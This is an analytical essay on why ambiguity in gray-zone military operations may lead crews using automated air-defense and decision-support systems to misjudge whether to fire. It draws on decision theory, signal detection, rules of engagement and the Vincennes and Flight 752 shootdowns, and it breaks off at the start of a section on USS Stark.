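# Human Judgment Failures in Ambiguous Military Operations with Autonomous Systems

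## Decisions to use force between peace and war

Military crews sometimes have only minutes or seconds to decide whether to fire on an aircraft, vessel or missile that they cannot confidently identify. Many crews use systems that detect and classify such objects automatically, and some of these systems can also fire on their own. The decision is especially hard in the gray zone, meaning hostile or coercive activity between states that stays below open war, because peacetime and wartime rules both seem to apply. Crews there risk killing airline passengers or starting a war if they fire, and losing their ship if they do not.

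Montgomery (2019) claimed in *Trust in the Machine* that the ambiguity of gray-zone operations contributes to a "higher-than-average likelihood of human judgment failures". Montgomery, a US Navy commander writing at the Naval War College, had stood bridge watches on an aircraft carrier in the Strait of Hormuz while Iranian speedboats made threatening runs at the ships. She proposed trusting machines more, provided that people can predict and understand what the machines do.

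The claim is about force decisions, which are decisions to fire or hold fire on a particular target or contact. A contact is an object that sensors have detected and whose identity the crew may not yet know. A judgment failure is a force decision that the information available at the time did not support, whatever its outcome. Montgomery retells the case of a lieutenant in Afghanistan who in 2008 let a helicopter fire on four unidentified men near the site of a roadside bomb. The lieutenant had no authority to approve the attack, and he could list twelve questions that he had no time to settle. The men turned out to be insurgents, but Montgomery concludes that the lieutenant got lucky. A decision can also end badly even though the evidence available at the time supported it.

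Her paper opens with a fictional scene. The destroyer USS Nitze is passing within 12 nautical miles of Fiery Cross Reef, a Chinese outpost in the South China Sea, to show that the United States does not accept China's claims there. It is dusk, so the crew's eyes are still adjusting and infrared sensors lose contrast. The ship's combat system, Aegis, can shoot down incoming missiles by itself, but the captain has set it to wait for an operator's permission, as is standard in peacetime. The combat center reports inbound missiles, and less than five seconds remain when the call to battle stations goes out. Supersonic cruise missiles hit the ship while its interceptors are still climbing.

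Parts of this have a factual basis. Montgomery cites a 2018 news report that China had put missiles of this type on the reef. In 2016, three Chinese warships and two fighter jets responded when a US destroyer sailed past it. At Mach 3, roughly a kilometer a second, a missile from the reef would cover 12 nautical miles in about 22 seconds. Montgomery concedes that China had given no sign it meant to shoot.

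The scene is an odd illustration of her claim because it shows the danger of delay rather than ambiguity. Everyone aboard recognizes the missiles, but the need for a person to use a key delays the launch. The captain's earlier choice of setting dooms the ship, but it may not have been a judgment failure given what the captain knew then, including the risk that an accidental launch would look like an American attack. To show the effect of ambiguity, Montgomery relies on real cases, chiefly the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. She gives no error rate for gray-zone operations or for the average with which she compares them.

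### What the gray zone covers

Congress instructed the US intelligence agencies to write a common vocabulary for gray-zone activity. The result, the National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024), places the gray zone between armed conflict and peaceful diplomacy, trade and personal contact. States and other actors in the gray zone use coercive or subversive means, violent or not, to gain at others' expense, breaking international norms or exploiting the lack of them.

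The definition excludes armed conflict, which the council describes as a protracted confrontation with widespread use of physical or lethal force. A single exchange of missiles might not qualify as armed conflict. The definition also excludes ordinary diplomacy and commerce, as well as isolated incidents that no state meant as coercion. The council distinguishes gray-zone activities from irregular warfare and from hybrid warfare, which combines them with conventional military operations.

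Two details in the lexicon matter more to a crew on watch than the boundaries do. The council notes that gray-zone campaigns are often deliberately ambiguous about their aims and sponsors. An opponent may therefore have created some of the crew's uncertainty, and waiting may not resolve it. The council also distinguishes a military provocation from an exercise by its main purpose, which is to draw a response rather than to train forces. Two aircraft could fly the same pattern, one to provoke and one to train, and produce identical radar tracks.

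The National Intelligence Council says the agencies went so long without an agreed definition of the term partly because US adversaries have no matching concept and because analysts' own biases might decide what counts. Chinese and Russian leaders regard some of these activities as routine statecraft and accuse Washington of them too, so Beijing could see the Nitze's passage as a gray-zone provocation. An older definition, from a US Special Operations Command white paper excerpted in *Defining the Gray Zone Challenge* (Maxwell, 2015), includes ambiguity about the nature of the conflict, the parties to it, or the law and policy that apply. One reader replied that "cold war" would serve equally well as a term.

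The choice of definition affects how much of Montgomery's claim can be tested. If gray-zone operations are ambiguous by definition, half of the claim is automatically true, and only the other half, that people then misjudge more often, can be tested. Under the council's definition, ambiguity is common but not guaranteed. Both definitions describe relations between states or groups, not individual contacts. Operators may easily identify a Mach 3 missile in the gray zone yet struggle to identify an aircraft over a declared battlefield.

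### From detection to firing

Aegis is a convenient example of how a decision to use force is made, because it can carry out most of the steps itself. Engineers designed it in the late 1960s and developed it in the 1970s to defend warships against aircraft, cruise missiles, surface vessels and submarines. The steps below come from Montgomery's account of how it works.

The sequence begins with detection, which the machine performs. The ship's radar searches, tracks and guides missiles at the same time, and it can follow more than 100 targets. Errors can occur even at this stage, because turbulent air and a cluttered coastline can produce false contacts or hide real ones. The system then turns radar returns into a track, a record of the object's position, speed and direction.

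Aegis then identifies the track by comparing it with a set of criteria: its position, speed and course, whether the object is in the air, on the surface or under water, and its response to identification friend or foe (IFF). IFF is a radio query that a friendly or civilian aircraft's transponder should answer with a code. If an object has the speed and altitude of an aircraft and answers with a US military code, Aegis classifies it as a friendly aircraft. Operators watch the process on their consoles and can try to contact an unknown aircraft by radio.

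Knowing whose aircraft is approaching is rarely enough to decide whether to fire. Outside a declared war, another country's fighter may fly past a warship without attacking, so someone has to judge whether it shows hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent use of force. Rules of engagement treat hostile intent as grounds for self-defense. People are mainly responsible for this judgment. The criteria that Aegis applies include range, bearing, speed and whether the contact is closing, but not the contact's purpose. A crew that lets the system act on those criteria alone is using the contact's movement as a substitute for judging its intent.

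The commanding officer, or a delegated officer, then checks the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, against whom and with what weapons a force may fire, and decides whether to fire. Aegis can calculate the intercept, choose a weapon and launch it with no human action, but the Navy has deliberately put a break at this point, both in the system's programming and through the Fire Inhibit Switch, a keyed switch that disables the missile launchers. Operators whom Montgomery interviewed wanted to keep the break because they thought a decision to kill belongs to the commanding officer and because they did not trust the system enough to let it fire unprompted.

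US targeting doctrine divides the same process into six other steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. Montgomery also applies this cycle to defensive fire. None of these terms explicitly mentions judging intent, though in peacetime the other steps often depend on that judgment.

Even a fully automatic launch would involve human judgment, but the crew would have exercised it in advance, about a class of contacts, without having seen the one that turned up. Before a deployment, the crew learns what threats to expect in the region and loads Aegis with "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules for how to label a contact and what to do about it. Montgomery quotes a naval engineer's 1987 comment that a ship might have as many as seventy-five of them. A rule for labeling a contact can trigger a rule for engaging it, and John Gersh, who described the method in the *Naval Engineers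 Journal* that year, warned that the results were sometimes unexpected.

### In the loop and on the loop

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, classifies weapons by the human's role in their operation. With a human in the loop, the system does its task, then stops and cannot fire until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself unless a person stops it. If an overloaded or doubtful operator does nothing, the first system holds fire and the second fires. Neither role guarantees much if events move too fast for the person, and Scharre warns that a supervisor may not notice a malfunction until the damage has begun. With a human out of the loop, nobody can supervise the weapon or stop it in time. Scharre's example is the Harpy, a munition that circles over a wide area looking for enemy radars.

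Patriot, the US Army's land-based air-defense system, dates from the same period as Aegis and entered service in the mid-1980s. Its software estimates a target's speed and altitude, checks the transponder signal if the target is an aircraft, and marks anything that fits the profile of an enemy aircraft or missile as hostile on the operators' screens. Depending on the mode, the battery then waits for approval or fires automatically. Montgomery describes the batteries in Iraq in 2003 as running with humans on the loop. Scharre's account of the two occasions on which they shot down friendly aircraft is more specific and probably more reliable. He writes that an operator approved the first launch, but that the battery was in an auto-fire mode for the second, nine days later.

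Montgomery draws attention to the contrast between the Army and the Navy, whose machines do nearly the same thing. The Army expected heavy missile attacks on a fixed area and trained its crews to rely on the software. The Navy worried that a stray missile could cause an international incident, and left the decision to fire with the captain. How much crews left to the machines therefore depended at least as much on what their service feared as on what the machines could do.

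The Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not define "appropriate." It classified a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, the weapon could select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if a supervisor could override it. Aegis and Patriot meet that definition whenever their crews put them in automatic mode.

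Both have had such modes since the 1980s. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, traces automated air defense further back, to the 1960s, when designers concluded that existing defenses reacted too slowly to low-flying anti-ship missiles. Ship-mounted guns such as the American Phalanx had fully automatic tracking and targeting when they entered service in the late 1970s. She cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that 89 states operate some kind of air-defense system. Their operators, whether in the loop or on the loop, often have a couple of seconds to authorize force.

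The best-known accidents, those of 1988 and 2003, are evidence about how people work with rule-based automation, not machine learning. Montgomery calls Aegis artificial intelligence, but her definition covers any machine that accomplishes complex goals, and Aegis follows rules that people wrote. Scharre points out that software that learns from data can fail in ways that even its designers find hard to foresee, so the lessons of these accidents apply to it only in part.

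Much of the newer software supports decisions to use force without firing weapons itself. These decision-support systems identify, rank or recommend, and a person formally makes the final decision, the step that an autonomous weapon takes over. Bode notes that the cases with the most public reporting are the US military's Project Maven and systems in use in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. The same machine can fill both roles. Aegis is in effect a decision-support system when its launchers are locked, because it then only shows the captain what is around the ship and what could hit it. Bode doubts that a formal human decision secures much control in such arrangements, because the person relies on the software for part of the thinking and has less time to question its output.

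Montgomery's argument makes one claim about people and another about machines, and the first could be true even if the second is false. If a crew cannot tell what a contact intends because information is missing, the computer may lack that information too. Whether ambiguity raises the rate of human error is therefore a separate question from whether automation lowers or raises that rate. Errors here include both failing to answer an attack and firing on a harmless contact.

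## Four kinds of ambiguity in a force decision

Decision theorists distinguish risk from ambiguity. Under risk, people don't know what will happen but do know the odds, as at a roulette wheel. Under ambiguity, they don't know the odds because relevant information is missing. A crew that knew from long records that one silent drone in fifty carries explosives would face a risk, but crews in the gray zone seldom have such a figure.

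In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961), a former Marine officer then working as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued that many reasonable people treat risk and ambiguity differently. He was challenging Leonard Savage's theory that a rational person's choices reveal a single, consistent probability for every event. His best-known counterexample is a bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn. In one version on EconPort, an economics teaching site, the urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player picks a color and wins $100 if a ball of that color is drawn.

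Many people would rather bet on red, which has exactly a one-in-three chance, than on black, which could have any chance from zero to two in three. When the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", many switch to "black or yellow", because they know that 60 of the 90 balls win. No single estimate of black's chance fits both choices. The first implies that black has less than a one-in-three chance, and the second implies that it has more, since yellow wins either way.

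Ellsberg's explanation was that people under ambiguity act conservatively. They do not actually expect the worst, but they give it more weight than their own best estimate would justify. His formula values a bet at

ρ × (expected payoff on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected payoff that the evidence allows),

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the estimate. Suppose ρ is one half and the best guess is 30 black balls. Red is then worth $33 and black $17, but black-or-yellow is worth $67 and red-or-yellow only $50, which matches what people choose.

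A captain cannot apply this so simply, because firing and holding fire each have a terrible worst case. Suppose the evidence about a contact is compatible with any chance of attack between 2 and 40 percent. A captain who thinks mainly of losing the ship will act as if the chance were near the top of that range, and one who thinks mainly of killing bystanders or starting a war will act as if it were near the bottom. So ambiguity alone does not predict whether a crew will fire too readily or too late, which also depends on how much harm each error would do and how common attackers are.

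### How officers deal with missing information

Officers can often gather more information before they decide, unlike people betting on Ellsberg's urn. In *Coping with Uncertainty*, Lipshitz and Strauss (1997) studied how officers handle uncertainty in practice. They asked 102 students at the Israeli military's staff college, mostly officers between captain and lieutenant colonel, to describe a decision under uncertainty from their own service. The students wrote their accounts before their decision-making course began, so that the course would not influence them. Lipshitz and Strauss defined uncertainty broadly, as a sense of doubt that blocks or delays action, and analyzed 122 instances of it.

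In 36 instances, the officer's information was missing, incomplete or unreliable. In 54, the officer could not make sense of the situation, most often because the information had more than one plausible meaning. In the remaining 32, the officer faced conflicting options, which were nearly always equally attractive. These officers had trouble interpreting information more often than they lacked it, which is a reason to be cautious about remedies that only provide more data.

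The officers also responded differently to different kinds of doubt. When they lacked information, their most common response, in a third of instances, was to fill the gap with an assumption that they would drop if new evidence contradicted it. Those who could not make sense of the situation most often looked for more information, asked for advice or fell back on standard procedure. Those torn between options tended to weigh pros and cons. No officer estimated the odds numerically. Officers ignored the doubt, gambled or acted on a hunch in only 14 instances, though Lipshitz and Strauss suspect that some were reluctant to admit to this. The accounts are recollections, some of the subgroups are tiny, and the study did not measure the quality of the decisions. In a paper also called *Coping with uncertainty*, Van den Heuvel, Alison and Power (2014) later extended the scheme from individuals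 to a team of senior police officers in a hostage negotiation.

Lipshitz and Strauss also quote a 1987 study of fighter pilots by Cohen, Tolcott and McIntyre that is closer to a force decision. If sensors confirmed a threat but could not classify it, the pilots assumed the worst, reasoning that it was probably a new system and so more dangerous than the known ones. If sensors could not confirm any threat, the pilots assumed the best until they learned more. Their reasoning about unclassified threats is sensible in a war, when the enemy has every reason to field new weapons. Off a busy coast in peacetime, an unclassified contact might as easily be a harmless model missing from the library.

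### What the contact is and what it intends

In an invented case, a patrol ship is passing through a strait near a country that resents its presence but is not at war with it. Radar finds a small drone 9 kilometers away, closing at 30 meters per second, so it will arrive in five minutes. The drone does not respond to radio calls or the ship's IFF query. The ship's software displays it as "hostile, 85%". The captain does not know what the drone is, what it intends, what the software's output means, or which rules apply.

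More sensor data help most in establishing what the drone is. As it comes closer, a camera can show its size, its shape and perhaps something slung beneath it, and a receiver may pick up its control link. The crew might still learn the model but not the owner, because a film crew, a coast guard and a militia can all buy the same one. The drone's silence is weak evidence of a threat. Small commercial drones often carry no transponder and no radio that could answer a call, so a harmless one would probably be silent too.

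Intent is harder to establish because sensors record only movement. A drone flying toward the ship may be filming it or about to hit it. A final dive would distinguish the two, but by then the crew might have only seconds left. The drone's operator may also not have decided whether to attack, in which case there is no settled intention for any sensor to detect.

The crew can get some evidence by turning the ship to see whether the drone follows, or by firing a flare to see whether it veers off. The crew learns a good deal if the drone leaves, but less if it keeps coming, because the operator may not have understood the warning, or a state may be keeping the drone on course to test the ship's reactions.

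Misread behavior has led to many deaths on land. Gaston (2017) recounts that civilians in Afghanistan died because they got too close to checkpoints or convoys, because they ran away when international forces approached, or while they were tending irrigation ditches or crops. In each case, soldiers assumed that the behavior signified an imminent threat. If approaching, fleeing and staying put can all count as hostile, behavior does little to help soldiers distinguish attackers from anyone else. Gaston also acknowledges that a broad view of hostile intent gives soldiers the flexibility to respond to critical threats. With a narrower view, some of them would presumably have waited too long to respond.

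### What the machine's output means

"Hostile, 85%" may not mean that 85 of every 100 such drones are attackers, though the captain might read it that way. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel and published with its own observations, contrasts two sorts of software. Rule-based software always produces the same output from the same input, so "hostile" means that a contact met written criteria. Software that has learned from data instead measures how closely a contact matches the objects labeled hostile in its training data.

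A score of this second sort measures resemblance. It can serve as a probability only if the developers have checked past scores against what the contacts turned out to be, using contacts like those in this strait. The ICRC adds that adversaries who behave unpredictably or deceptively can quickly make training data obsolete. To judge whether that has happened, the crew would need to find out before sailing what data the system was trained on and how the developers tested it, because another minute of radar tracking would not settle the question.

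The word "hostile" can itself mislead. On a Patriot operator's screen, it means that a track fits a profile, not that anyone has judged the contact's intent. A captain who reads it as a finding of hostile intent has let the software make a legal decision it was not built to make. The ICRC holds that technical indicators can never replace human judgment about whether a person or object is a lawful target.

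People who doubt their own perception may still rely on a system's output. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) designed a task to create ambiguity rather than known odds. In their first experiment, 135 participants saw a series of images marked with enemy or ally symbols, each for 650 milliseconds, and then had to recall which symbol one of them had carried. A robot gave a random opinion, and the researchers never revealed who had been right. When the robot disagreed, participants who changed their answer had started out less confident (49 on a 100-point scale) than those who kept it (66). The task had a correct answer that participants had seen, so it resembles identifying the drone more than guessing its purpose.

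### Which rules apply

Navigation data can show the captain whether the ship is inside another state's territorial waters, but no sensor can establish whether the two states are in an armed conflict. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005) are the basic American orders and cover Defense Department operations worldwide. They permit self-defense against a hostile act (an attack or other use of force against US forces) or demonstrated hostile intent.

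The drone has committed no hostile act, so the decision depends on whether it has shown hostile intent. Hostile intent requires a threat of imminent force, but these rules leave a great deal to judgment because "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate and whoever decides must rely on the facts known at the time. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) traces the definition to a single subparagraph of the instruction.

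Rules of engagement can put certain targets or places off limits, but they never take away the right of self-defense. The American rules make defending the unit an obligation as well as a right, so a commander can also breach them by failing to defend it. Ordinary troops generally see only a summary of the rules, often on a pocket card. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for US military lawyers, tells lawyers to learn how weapons and missions work and operators to learn the legal limits, so that both "speak the same language".

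If the states are in an armed conflict, the law of armed conflict also applies. Its principle of distinction requires forces to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Montgomery takes this wording from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified. She traces American practice to the Lieber Code, a set of orders Lincoln issued during the Civil War.

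The two bodies of rules can differ on whether the crew may shoot down the same drone. In an armed conflict, the crew could shoot down a military drone because it belonged to the enemy, even if it was flying away, but in peacetime they would have to wait for a threat. An adversary who keeps it unclear whether there is an armed conflict therefore makes it unclear what the crew has to establish before firing.

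### When self-defense and distinction pull apart

Montgomery argues that crews in the gray zone enter a "moral gray zone" as well, in which self-defense and distinction may conflict. Laid out in steps, her argument is roughly this:

1. Crews have an inherent right to defend themselves.
2. They also have a duty to distinguish civilians from lawful targets.
3. Faster weapons leave them less time to decide, while the amount of information to sort through has grown.
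4. In the gray zone they may therefore be unable to tell what a contact is before an attack would land.
5. They must then either fire without having made the distinction, or wait and risk being hit.

Her claim that ambiguity makes judgment failures more likely does not follow from these five steps. If the evidence really is balanced, either choice may be defensible. Ambiguity could then lead to more dead civilians and sunken ships without more judgment failures.

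The second step needs care because the legal duty of distinction may not apply when the dilemma arises. Montgomery herself writes that the law of armed conflict applies to forces already engaged in conflict, and gray-zone operations usually fall short of that. This makes little moral difference. Killing airline passengers is wrong even when there is no war, and US military policy is to follow the principles of the law of war in other operations too.

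Her practical advice shows how hard it is to avoid the last step. She writes that crews in the gray zone should trust the machine, because they may otherwise react too late to save themselves. But she also writes that rules should direct them to trust the human, because of the danger of accidental escalation and the difficulty of telling civilians from combatants. For a threat so grave that survival would override distinction, she says commanders must work out and practice the trigger for such a response long before they need it.

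A lawyer might object that the two principles cannot conflict. Self-defense permits force only when it is necessary to stop an attack that is under way or imminent, and only in proportion to that attack. An airliner on its normal route is attacking nobody, so self-defense gives no right to shoot it down. A commander with full information would therefore see no conflict with the duty to spare it.

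This objection is correct about the principles, but it does not help the crew much. Whether force is necessary depends on whether an attack is coming, and the crew does not know that. Commanders have to act on what they reasonably believe, and a reasonable belief can be false. Montgomery's moral gray zone is better understood as a shortage of evidence than as a clash of duties. Her hope that machines could improve both self-defense and respect for the law is then plausible where sensors can collect the missing evidence, such as the drone's type. It is much less plausible where sensors cannot, as with the drone's purpose.

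Necessity still limits the use of force while there is time for alternatives. When the drone is five minutes away, the patrol ship can issue warnings, turn away or try to jam the drone's control link, so firing would be hard to justify. When the drone is thirty seconds and 900 meters away, few alternatives remain. Proportionality then favors a short burst from a gun over a weapon that might hit the fishing boats beyond. In the law of armed conflict, however, proportionality means a different test, in which an attacker must compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage. A captain who is unsure which law applies will not know which test to use.

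The drone is an easy case in one respect, because nobody is aboard. Shooting down a harmless one would destroy somebody's property and might cause a diplomatic incident, or worse if its owner wanted a pretext, but it would not by itself kill 290 people, as the Vincennes did. A crew facing an uncrewed aircraft can therefore reasonably worry more about wrongly holding fire than a crew facing an aircraft that might have passengers.

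### What the commander knew at the time

Under the Rendulic rule, courts judge commanders on the circumstances they knew at the time, provided they took all feasible measures to find them out. The rule is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops destroyed much of northern Norway in 1944 because he feared a Soviet pursuit that mostly never came. A US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge, though not on others, because the danger had looked real to him. Under this rule, the discovery that the drone belongs to a team counting seabirds does not by itself make the captain of the patrol ship guilty. But the captain has a weak defense if there was time to look through the camera and one look would have shown whose drone it was.

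Montgomery points out that the spread of sensors has made the rule harder to apply. So much data now reaches a ship that it is no longer clear what counts as reasonably available, or how much searching is feasible. Her account of the Vincennes illustrates the problem. She writes that shooting was justified as self-defense, given what the commander could reasonably have known. She also writes that the ship's computer had correctly classified the airliner from its IFF code and recorded it as climbing, contrary to what the crew reported.

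The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first learning that the aircraft might be a threat, and he spent most of that time focused on a fight with Iranian speedboats. If he could feasibly have checked the data himself, they were available to him and his decision was a judgment failure. Otherwise, the failure belongs mainly to the people who gave him wrong information, and perhaps to whoever organized the work so that he depended on them.

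The US government told the International Court of Justice that the shootdown was incident to a lawful use of force. Montgomery contrasts this with a 1991 article by David Linnan in the *Yale Journal of International Law*, which called it "mistaken self-defense" and held that the mistake did not excuse the use of force. Linnan's view conflicts with the Rendulic rule less than it seems to, because he was writing about the responsibility of states and the rule concerns the guilt of individual commanders. A state can be liable for a mistake even if no officer should go to prison for it.

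The same standard should apply to a captain who holds fire and loses the ship. If the camera showed no payload and the drone had behaved for five minutes like the drones that film passing ships, waiting was defensible, even if the drone then hit the bridge.

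## Firing wrongly and holding fire wrongly

An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Army investigators found that no radar or other defense had detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded, according to ABC News' *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*. Nobody wrongly held fire, because nobody knew the drone was coming. Intelligence reports had marked the port as an unlikely target, but officers quoted in the Associated Press' *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* said that two generals had stationed troops there despite knowing that it lacked defenses against drones. If the officers are right, the failure was in planning rather than in a decision about whether to fire.

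A bad outcome therefore doesn't prove a judgment failure, just as the Afghanistan lieutenant's lucky outcome didn't prove good judgment. A fair verdict depends on how well anyone could have told hostile from harmless with the evidence available, and on how sure the crew needed to be before firing. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, partly from work on radar, treats these as separate quantities.

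### Telling hostile contacts from harmless ones

Suppose a crew combines everything it knows about a contact into one threat score. Hostile contacts score higher on average than harmless ones, but the scores overlap because some attackers fly like airliners and some harmless pilots come in fast with their transponders off. The crew picks a cutoff and fires on any contact that scores above it. It makes a wrong engagement when a harmless contact scores above the cutoff, and a wrong restraint when a hostile one scores below it.

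Sensitivity, usually written d′, measures how far apart the two groups are:

d′ = (average score of hostile contacts − average score of harmless contacts) / standard deviation.

The formula assumes that the scores in each group follow a normal, bell-shaped curve with the same spread. If the crew sets the cutoff halfway between the two averages, each error rate equals Φ(−d′/2), where d′ is the sensitivity and Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a given point. At a sensitivity of 3, the crew fires on 6.7% of harmless contacts and holds fire on 6.7% of hostile ones. At a sensitivity of 1.5, both figures rise to 22.7%.

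Moving the cutoff reduces one error but increases the other. At the lower sensitivity, a crew that still wants to miss only 6.7% of attackers must lower the cutoff to the average score of a harmless contact, and it will then fire on half of all harmless contacts. If it will accept firing on only 6.7% of harmless contacts, it will miss half of the attackers. To reduce both errors at once, the crew needs better evidence or a better way of using its existing evidence.

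This matters for Montgomery's claim because a rise in wrong engagements has at least two possible explanations. Crews may be worse at telling contacts apart, or they may be just as good at it but more willing to fire. To tell which, investigators also need to know how often crews hold fire against real attackers. Even a rise in both errors, like the one from 6.7% to 22.7% above, may reflect poorer evidence rather than poorer judgment.

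Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three allied American F-15s during the 2026 war, although identification friend or foe (IFF) systems exist to prevent this. Arda Mevlütoğlu, a defense analyst, explained in Anadolu Agency's *Körfez'de yoğun hava trafiği ve psikolojik baskı "dost ateşi" riskini artırıyor* that an IFF query always leaves some uncertainty, because the other aircraft's set may have failed or an enemy may have broken the codes. He thought a friendly aircraft could be hit even if every IFF set had worked, with hundreds of aircraft, drones and missiles in the air at once.

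### How sure a crew has to be

Where the cutoff should lie depends on how bad each error would be. Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile, F the cost of a wrong engagement and H the cost of a wrong restraint. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the contact is harmless. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × H. Firing is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which happens when

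p > F / (F + H).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the crew should fire when hostility is more likely than not. If firing wrongly is four times as bad as holding fire wrongly, the threshold is 80%, and in the reverse case it is 20%. The rule needs only how bad one error is relative to the other, so it can be used even though nobody can put an exact figure on a destroyed airliner or a sunken frigate.

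The rule also applies only if firing is certain to stop the attack. If it works only with probability s, the threshold rises to F / (F + sH). If the two errors are equally bad and the interceptor works half the time, the crew should be at least 67% sure before firing, rather than 50%, because firing carries the same risk of killing bystanders but is less likely to save the ship.

The grave consequences of mistakes in the gray zone do not settle whether crews should be slower to fire. Montgomery writes that "tolerance for error is extremely low" there. She is thinking of accidental launches, and a high F does raise the threshold for firing. But H is high too, because a successful attack on an American destroyer could also start a war, besides killing its crew.

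The harm from each error depends on the contact and the action. F is small for a cheap drone with nobody aboard and enormous for an airliner. The same rule works for steps short of firing if F stands for the harm of taking the step needlessly. Needlessly warning a pilot by radio does almost no harm. If that harm is a thousandth of the harm from leaving an attack unanswered, and a warning could prevent the attack, the crew should send one whenever the probability of hostility is above about 0.1%, even if that probability is too low to justify firing.

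### Why the base rate can decide the matter

To apply the rule, the crew has to estimate p, and the output of a classifier is not p. Take an invented classifier that flags 99% of hostile contacts and only 2% of harmless ones. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a flagged contact is hostile as

0.99b / (0.99b + 0.02(1 − b)),

where b is the base rate, the share of all contacts that are in fact hostile. The results for 100,000 contacts are as follows.

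| Base rate | Hostile contacts flagged | Harmless contacts flagged | Chance that a flagged contact is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 1,998 | 4.7% |
| 1 in 20 | 4,950 | 1,900 | 72.3% |
| 1 in 5 | 19,800 | 1,600 | 92.5% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows, but when attackers are rare, even a small share of the harmless contacts far outnumbers them.

A crew that considers the two errors equally bad should fire on a flagged contact only when the base rate is above a threshold of about 1 in 50, so it should hold fire in the first row and fire in the other two. For a crew that considers a wrong engagement four times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the threshold is about 1 in 13, so it should fire only in the third row. A crew that knows only that the base rate is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5 faces ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense, and it can't tell whether to fire,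 however well it understands the classifier.

Even with a better classifier, most flagged contacts would be harmless when hostile contacts are very rare. Suppose developers cut false flags tenfold, to 0.2% of harmless contacts. If 1 in 20 contacts were hostile, a flagged contact would be hostile 96% of the time, but if only 1 in 1,000 were, it would still be harmless two times out of three.

The assumed base rate can easily affect the odds of hostility more than the machine's output does. A flag from the original classifier multiplies those odds by about 50. A commander who hears that an attack is expected, and so moves from the base rate in the first row to the one in the third, multiplies them by about 250 before anyone has looked at the contact. Alerts imply a change in the base rate but seldom include a number for it.

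Crews also have to decide which base rate applies. On the night of an expected raid, attackers may make up a much larger share than usual of all aircraft near a city, but their share of the aircraft that have just left its civilian airport stays close to zero.

### Flight 752

On January 8, 2020, a missile unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 and shot it down about five minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American soldiers in Iraq that night in retaliation for the drone strike that killed the Iranian commander Qassem Soleimani, and its troops were bracing for a counter-strike, according to The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing*. Iran raised its air defense alert at about 4:00 a.m. and made the military responsible for clearing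 departures. World of Aviation reported that the military cleared flight 752 at 6:10.

In its July 2020 report, Iran's aviation authority blamed the error on a failure to account for the unit's new position after a recent move, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020). This left the unit's picture of the sky 107 degrees out. DW quoted the authority as writing that the mistake "initiated a hazard chain". Iran's final report, in March 2021, gave the misalignment as 105 degrees. It again concluded that the unit had misidentified the airliner as a "hostile target", according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*.

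Canada appointed its own investigators, the Forensic Team, who concluded in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* that the operator fired deliberately but had probably misidentified the aircraft. A 105-degree error would have made an airliner coming from the airport in the southeast seem to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

The alert and the misalignment would have compounded each other. The alert gave the operator good reason to expect more attackers than usual and so to need less evidence before firing. The misalignment made that evidence worse by making departing civilian aircraft appear to be on the course of an incoming attack. It also put the contact in the wrong group, since the military had cleared the aircraft minutes earlier and the chance that it was hostile was close to zero, whatever the state of alert.

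The operator may not have known that such an aircraft was in the air. A military coordination center had civilian radar data and the flight's details, but Iran has not shown whether anyone passed them to the missile unit. The Canadian investigators' *Command and Control Failures* describes this as a critical question that Iran still has to answer.

There is still a strong case for calling the launch a judgment failure. The unit had probably been operating for six hours, and a constant error of that size would have displaced every aircraft on the operator's display, so there was time to notice it. More importantly, by Iran's own account, recounted in the Forensic Team's *Operator Action #1*, the operator had to contact a coordination center to verify the target and get approval, but he fired without a reply. Such a check is meant to bring in information that a single launcher lacks. An operator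 who believed that a cruise missile was seconds away would have felt that he could not wait, but the loss of contact with the center was also a reason to doubt his own reading of the situation.

This account relies heavily on evidence from Iran, the state that fired the missiles. The Canadian team complained repeatedly about how little Iran had disclosed, and could not establish where the coordination center was. The order of events is consistent with the idea that a high alert lowers the threshold for firing, but the available evidence does not show how much the alert contributed compared with the misalignment.

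### USS Stark

Late on May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles in international waters in the Persian Gulf. The attack killed 37 sailors and wounded 21 (Crane, 2019, *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*). The ship never fired a weapon. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp completed the formal investigation that June. A redacted copy that the U.S. Navy (2018) released sets out what the crew knew minute by minute.

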